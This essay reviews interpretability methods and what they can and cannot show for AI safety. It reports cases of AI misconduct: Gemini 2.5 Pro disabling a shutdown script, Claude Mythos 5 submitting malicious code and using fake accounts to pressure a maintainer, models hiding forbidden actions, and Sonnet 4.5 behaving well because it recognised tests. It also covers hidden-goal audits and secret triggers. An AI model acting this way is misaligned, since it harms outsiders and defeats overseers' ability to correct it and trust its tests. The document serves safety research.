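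Averaging over prompts loses information. Two neurons with a similarity of 0.9 on half the prompts and 0.1 on the rest get the same score, 0.5, as two with a similarity of 0.5 on every prompt. The first pair shares a role only on some inputs, much as head 9.9 works differently for the two name orders. If two neurons appear together in only one prompt's circuit, their score depends on that prompt alone.

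The results on capitals were good. For the question about Dallas, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Removing a group labelled "Dallas Texas" lowered this to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%, while removing a group for capital cities made the model answer "Texas". The system found these steps without a person reading the graph. On groups people had made by hand, its descriptions of inputs scored about as well as an expert's (0.774 against 0.779), and its descriptions of outputs scored better (0.812 against 0.648), though the system kept the best of 20 attempts.

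A test on harmful medical advice shows how far the labels can be trusted. Arora and colleagues used a prompt in which an impatient user asks about leftover pills, plus more than 150 variants that produced harmful advice at very different rates. They sorted the neurons into 20 groups, then removed or doubled each group on the original prompt. With no neurons changed, 28% of the answers were harmful.

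| Automatic label | Harmful answers with the group removed | With the group doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | 12% | 90% |
| Urgent medication reminders | 0% | 52% |
| Medication safety deflection | 0% | 38% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | 56% | 38% |

The first two groups are a success. One responds to "pills" and steers the model towards safety, while the other responds to "ridiculous" in the user's complaint. Their influence also correlated with the rate of harmful answers across the variants (−0.70 and 0.71). But removing "medication safety deflection", which sounds like a safeguard, eliminated the harmful answers, and removing "unsafe pill advice framing" doubled them. Arora and colleagues say the third group seems to be needed for following instructions in general. So a label can summarise a group's profile over a dataset fairly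 well and still mislead readers about what removing the group will do.

### Probe prompting

*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026), the latest version of a November 2025 proposal, starts with one graph and uses extra prompts to find out what its features do. Gemma-2-2B's graph for the question about Dallas has 1,182 features. A language model writes four or five short probes on the same concepts, such as "A state in the United States is Texas", and the researchers record where each feature is most active.

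One feature peaks on "is" in the original question, but on the probes it also peaks on "the" and "as", always just before "capital". It is therefore named "Say (capital)" rather than treated as a detector for "is". Fixed rules give every feature one of four roles: it detects one particular word, responds to a family of related words, is spread over the whole prompt, or promotes an upcoming word. Features with the same role and name form a group.

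To test the groups, Birardi and Paulo tried to swap one answer for another. They suppressed the features for Indiana and its capital, for example, and strengthened those for Minnesota, which changed the model's answer from "Indianapolis" to the beginning of "St. Paul". Attention was free to respond, unlike in the graph itself. The table gives the share of successful swaps for the groups, for random features from the same layers, and for the features with the most influence in the graph:

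| Question | Groups | Random features | Most influential features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Author of the book with a character | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founder of the company behind a product | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| First name of a painting's artist | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The groups clearly contain something that influence alone does not capture. But Birardi and Paulo counted successes generously. For each pair, they took the best result from seven combinations of groups and searched for a better strength when the default failed. They gave the random features three tries, with the same search over strengths.

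Grouping features by hand worked about as well as grouping them automatically and used far fewer features. With Dallas as the target and the other 49 states as starting points, the automatic groups succeeded 40 times and a person's groups 38 times. But each attempt strengthened about 97 features on average with the automatic groups and only 4 with the person's. The person had presumably picked out the features that matter most, while the automatic rules grouped all features with the same name.

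Grouping also hides differences between members. When Birardi and Paulo tried to change the model's answer from Vermont's capital to that of Kansas, it output "Hutchinson", a Kansas city that isn't the capital. The "Kansas" group apparently represented Kansas cities in general. The four roles are coarse too. When the researchers clustered some 8,000 features without using their rules, standard criteria gave 8 to 13 as the best number of clusters, and one role split into two quite different populations. In the Dallas graph, 724 of the 1,182 features belonged to none of the eight groups shown.

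Neither method produces groups that hold across the whole model. Birardi and Paulo say that a feature with several meanings needs only one clear role within the family of prompts under study. A second family of prompts would need new probes and might put the same feature in a different group, so the groups from many datasets can't simply be merged. All four of Birardi and Paulo's tests use the same kind of two-step factual question, in English and in one model.

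### One average map for each layer

The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic introduced in 2026, takes averaging much further. It reduces everything that happens between a layer and the end of the model to one matrix. Elie, in *J-space, open models*, explains the measurement: nudge the residual stream at a layer, record how the final layer moves, and average the response over many positions and prompts. Written as a formula:

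J<sub>ℓ</sub> = E[∂h<sub>final</sub> / ∂h<sub>ℓ</sub>]

Here h<sub>ℓ</sub> is the vector at layer ℓ, h<sub>final</sub> is the vector at the last layer, and E is the average. The expression in brackets is the Jacobian, a table of slopes that gives the effect of each coordinate of h<sub>ℓ</sub> on each coordinate of h<sub>final</sub>. Combining the average Jacobian with the matrix that turns the final vector into token scores gives each token a direction at layer ℓ. Researchers can use these directions to read which tokens an intermediate activation tends to promote, even if the model never outputs them.

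The map applies to any input, as a virtual weight does. But it describes a layer's typical effect, and the actual slopes change with the text. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that some positions have very noisy gradients, which distort the average because every position counts equally. For example, suppose the slope is 1 at 99 positions and the measured slope at one noisy position is 201. The average is (99 + 201) / 100 = 3, which is three times too large for the 99 positions and far too small for the other one.

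The successor, the J++ lens, clusters the activations at each layer, calculates a separate Jacobian for each cluster, and combines the Jacobians using learned weights. In the example, one cluster would have a slope of 1 and the other a slope of 201, and giving the second a weight of zero would restore the right value for the 99. According to Anthropic, the main effect of the learned weights is indeed to remove clusters that give poor readings. With some further changes, including a gradient calculation similar to RelP's, the new lens more reliably revealed the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

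Averages in circuit search can fail because opposite effects cancel, and here they fail because a few extreme values dominate. In both cases, separating the contexts first gives a better description. The J++ lens, however, discards some contexts and merges the clusters back into a single map for each layer. If the discarded contexts contain only noise, nothing is lost. If the model uses the layer differently in those contexts, the lens has become more accurate on the others by no longer describing these. Better readings on the evaluation prompts can't show which is true, but separate maps for each cluster might, since they would show where a layer's effect changes.

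This also matters for the neuron surveys, because Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens to read what neurons contribute. If later layers use the same vector in two ways depending on context, an average map may show only the more common use. Shone and Dunlap also removed neurons and moved outputs between layers, which partly guards against this problem because it tests the model's actual response.

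## Use in safety investigations: which questions need a general account

An explanation that covers only some contexts may still be enough for safety work, depending on the question. "Why did the model delete those files?" is about one or a few inputs that the investigators already have. "Will the model ever delete files without permission?" is about every input the model may receive. One example is enough to answer yes, but answering no means making a claim about all inputs, most of which nobody has tried.

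### Explaining an incident

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes resisted shutdown. In the test, the model solved maths problems in a computer terminal and used a command to get each new one. The researchers warned it that requesting another problem would lead to its shutdown before it had finished them all. The model had access to the shutdown script and sometimes disabled it, even when the prompt included an explicit request not to resist.

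Gemini's written reasoning suggested a harmless explanation: it could not both finish the problems and accept shutdown, and it sometimes put the problems first. To test this, the researchers added to the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority, and Gemini then complied every time. They had considered methods for examining the model's internals, but these required a lot of resources and turned out to be unnecessary.

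This answer is convincing for Gemini in that test, but it doesn't explain much beyond it. Palisade, another research group, found that some Codex programming models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer prompt. The DeepMind team could only guess why, because it had no access to those models' weights.

A more serious case raised the same difficulty. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models in its cybersecurity tests had acted against real people. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the test in ways that affected outsiders. AISI (2026) reports that in the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a software project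 and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt caused no harm.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames this and three earlier incidents on poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic and AISI then investigated the Mythos 5 runs separately. Both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models tested, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two disagree about why newer models behaved better. Training may have improved them, or they may have realised they were in a test. Even a perfect explanation of the nine runs wouldn't settle which, because the answer depends on what the newer models do when they don't suspect a test.

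### Showing that a behaviour is absent

Investigators can check whether a model has already done something by searching a finite set of records, though the search can still miss cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems during tests. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but it missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

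Records of past behaviour are weaker evidence about new inputs. If a behaviour never appears in n independent tests, we can be 95% confident that its rate on similar inputs is below about 3/n. After 1,000 clean tests, the rate could still be 0.3%, which is 3,000 cases a day for a model that holds a million conversations a day. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as it does elsewhere.

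When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly dropped to 0%. According to Nanda and colleagues, the model had become much better at recognising tests and deliberately chose the most ethical action to pass. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's activations that represented awareness of being tested. When they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%. The subtraction might itself have caused some of the bad behaviour if the direction also contained concepts related to misalignment, though Nanda and colleagues doubt that it did here. Without any detailed account of the mechanism, the experiment showed that the 0% rate was falsely reassuring. But the subtraction only partly removed the model's awareness of tests, so the experiment could not put an upper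 limit on how often the model would misbehave.

The claim that a model has no hidden goal is harder still to support. In one practice exercise, a group of researchers trains a model to have a hidden goal, and others who don't know the goal try to find it. Nanda and colleagues think this is a good test of understanding because the organisers know the right answer. But they also point out that the searchers had a dataset that included some of the suspicious training documents, so some of their solutions amounted to a sophisticated text search, which might not work on a real hidden goal.

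Even success in a fair test would show only that a method can find goals like the planted one. The title of a January 2026 entry on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* makes a similarly limited claim, that auditing before release can catch "an overt saboteur". If the same audit finds nothing in another model, that model may have no such goal, or it may have one that the audit can't detect.

Collecting more explanations of single inputs can't close this gap. Suppose a model behaves badly only when its input contains a secret string of eight lowercase letters. There are about 209 billion such strings, so random testing will almost certainly miss it. An attribution graph for any other prompt will miss it too, because the features that detect the string won't be active. A dictionary trained on ordinary text may have no feature for the string. The weights contain the mechanism whatever the input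 is, but researchers would have to examine the weights themselves to find it.

Ruling out one behaviour takes a detailed account of a small part of the model and at least a rough limit on what the rest can do, but not necessarily an account of the whole model. Nanda and colleagues give the example of the claim that a model's refusals depend on one direction in its activations, which predicts that removing the direction will make the model comply with harmful requests. This is a general claim about one mechanism, and researchers can test it on as many requests as they like. If they removed a similar direction behind some harmful behaviour, they would still have to show that nothing else in the model can produce the behaviour before concluding that it will never occur. They can't assume this, because in GPT-2 small, backup name movers take over when the main heads are removed.

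Developers combine several kinds of evidence. An Anthropic risk assessment has seven headings of evidence for its claim that a model could not have undermined the company's alignment tests. One is "Exploratory interpretability investigations", and others cover the model's limited reliability on complex tasks and exercises with deliberately misaligned models.

### Why two teams changed course

Google DeepMind's team announced in December 2025 that it had given up complete reverse engineering as its main aim. It now chooses problems that matter for the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and measures progress on "proxy tasks", tests on current models that stand in for the real goal. It tries the simplest methods first, including ones that don't require looking inside the model.

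Some of the team's reasons would disappear if reverse engineering were going well, so they are evidence about the gap itself:

- Models store concepts in superposition, including across layers.
- Models compensate when researchers remove a part, which makes the results of interventions hard to interpret.
- Dictionaries of features leave a substantial error that shows no sign of going away. Larger dictionaries find new concepts in what used to be error, so the error isn't just interference.
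- Models now work through long chains of sampled text, conversations and software tools, which makes the whole procedure much more complicated than one prediction.
- Models built to be readable show no sign of becoming cheap enough to compete with the best ordinary ones.

Nanda and colleagues also cite urgency, because they consider it plausible that AGI will arrive within two to five years and particularly value work that would be useful by then. Another reason is that current models show deception, awareness of being tested and other behaviour that earlier ones lacked, so researchers can study these problems directly. Someone who expects AGI much later could reject the urgency and still accept every item in the list above.

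The team's experience with SAEs in 2024 also shaped its view of how to measure progress. It had improved the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction error without learning whether SAEs were useful. It learned more by testing the prediction that classifiers built from a few SAE features would work better on unfamiliar data because they were easier to interpret. The prediction was mostly wrong, but the team still found SAEs useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for.

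Anthropic's team followed a year later. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had mainly aimed at "fully understanding the mechanisms of neural network models" by breaking them into interpretable components. It now gives more weight to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to describing models' cognition at other levels of abstraction. The Jacobian lens, which shows what a layer tends to promote without tracing how, seems to fit that description.

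Lindsey argues for present-day safety work because it is urgent. Models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so people who read only the text may miss a problem. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Models have also attacked real systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, so Anthropic increasingly needs to find out why and explain it publicly. These needs would be just as urgent if full reverse engineering were five years from success, so they are not evidence that it will fail.

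The new priorities favour questions that don't need a global account. An investigation concerns known inputs, and a monitor checks whether the model is doing something on the current input, rather than whether it ever will. But a monitor still has to work on inputs its designers never saw. Nanda and colleagues describe a lie detector that recognises only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but fail to detect strategic deception.

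### The case for continuing

The best reason to want a fuller account is the demand for assurance. Nanda and colleagues suspect that networks have a readable structure, which shows the main factors behind their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules that also matter. They are willing to ignore the tail or put limits on its effects. That seems sensible for explaining an incident, where people often want to know only the main factors, but a rare harmful behaviour might depend on the tail. Limits on the tail's effects would be enough if they could be set tightly. In the work on compact proofs, however, errors without a known structure made such limits too loose to be useful, even in a tiny model.

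Whether a fuller account is feasible is a separate question. Researchers who still pursue one generally blame the choice of units for the difficulties so far. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs at a single layer usually made a language model predict about as badly as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. Circuits of SAE features need SAEs at several layers, which could make the predictions even worse. His later work on parameter decomposition avoids dictionaries of activations and arguably loses less accuracy. But it has answered only part of the objection about error, and only in a small model, where the decomposition still failed under a long search for damaging combinations.

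Cammarata is more optimistic. He argues that researchers can already understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, and that AI agents can run the experiments in large numbers. If he is right, superposition in neurons is a much smaller obstacle than DeepMind's team believes, and the method avoids dictionary error because it uses no dictionary. But the argument doesn't deal with self-repair or with computations spread over long conversations, and understanding most neurons is not enough to show that a behaviour is absent. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in the idea during talks with Goodfire about a possible acquisition or partnership.

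A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* doubted that Newton or Darwin could have predicted how their theories would change the world, and objected that planning for impact within ten years steers people away from such discoveries. Nanda and colleagues accept that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but think too many already do. The historical examples support continuing some long-term research, but they don't help anyone choose which research to continue, since curiosity also led many people to theories that failed.

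Bushnaq, Nanda and Lindsey disagree on these questions, but all three contributed to Sharkey, Batson and colleagues' *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025). DeepMind's team does not say that reverse engineering should stop. It calls the ambitious approach one bet among several and asks that it, like the others, show results on practical tasks. That is a fair way to judge methods meant to explain behaviour now. It is a poor test of a method whose main promise is to show that something never happens, because success at that may not be visible in any single task.

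### Doubts about every internal method

An older post, *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, argues that almost anything one might do with interpretability, especially detecting deceptive models, is probably better done without it. The shutdown investigation supports this, since reading the model's reasoning and changing a prompt were enough. Sonnet 4.5 is a counterexample, because its outward behaviour had misled the testers. Reading a model's reasoning also works less well as models write less of it down.

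Nanda (2025), in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, does not expect current lines of research to produce highly reliable ways of checking superintelligent systems, either by examining their internals or by other means. Interpretability methods make errors, researchers usually have no correct answer to compare them with, and it is hard to prove that deception is absent. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, report that several popular methods can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. They recommend testing each explanation against explicit alternatives. This would catch many false discoveries but would not show that a search had found everything.

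The doubt applies most strongly to methods that search for signs of deception, because such a search can always miss some. It applies less to proofs or estimates that cover all inputs, since these don't depend on recognising deception. So far, these methods work only for very small trained networks or for random ones, and someone would still have to define the forbidden behaviour precisely enough to prove anything about it.

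Nanda concludes that interpretability should be one layer of defence among several. Three checks that each miss one dangerous model in ten would together miss only one in a thousand if their failures were independent, but still one in ten if they all failed on the same models. The value of an internal method therefore depends on both how often it fails and whether it fails in different cases from the other checks. Sonnet 4.5 is an encouraging example because the behavioural tests gave misleading results but the intervention on the model's activations did not. Both methods might still fail on a model that had learned to hide its awareness of tests from such interventions.
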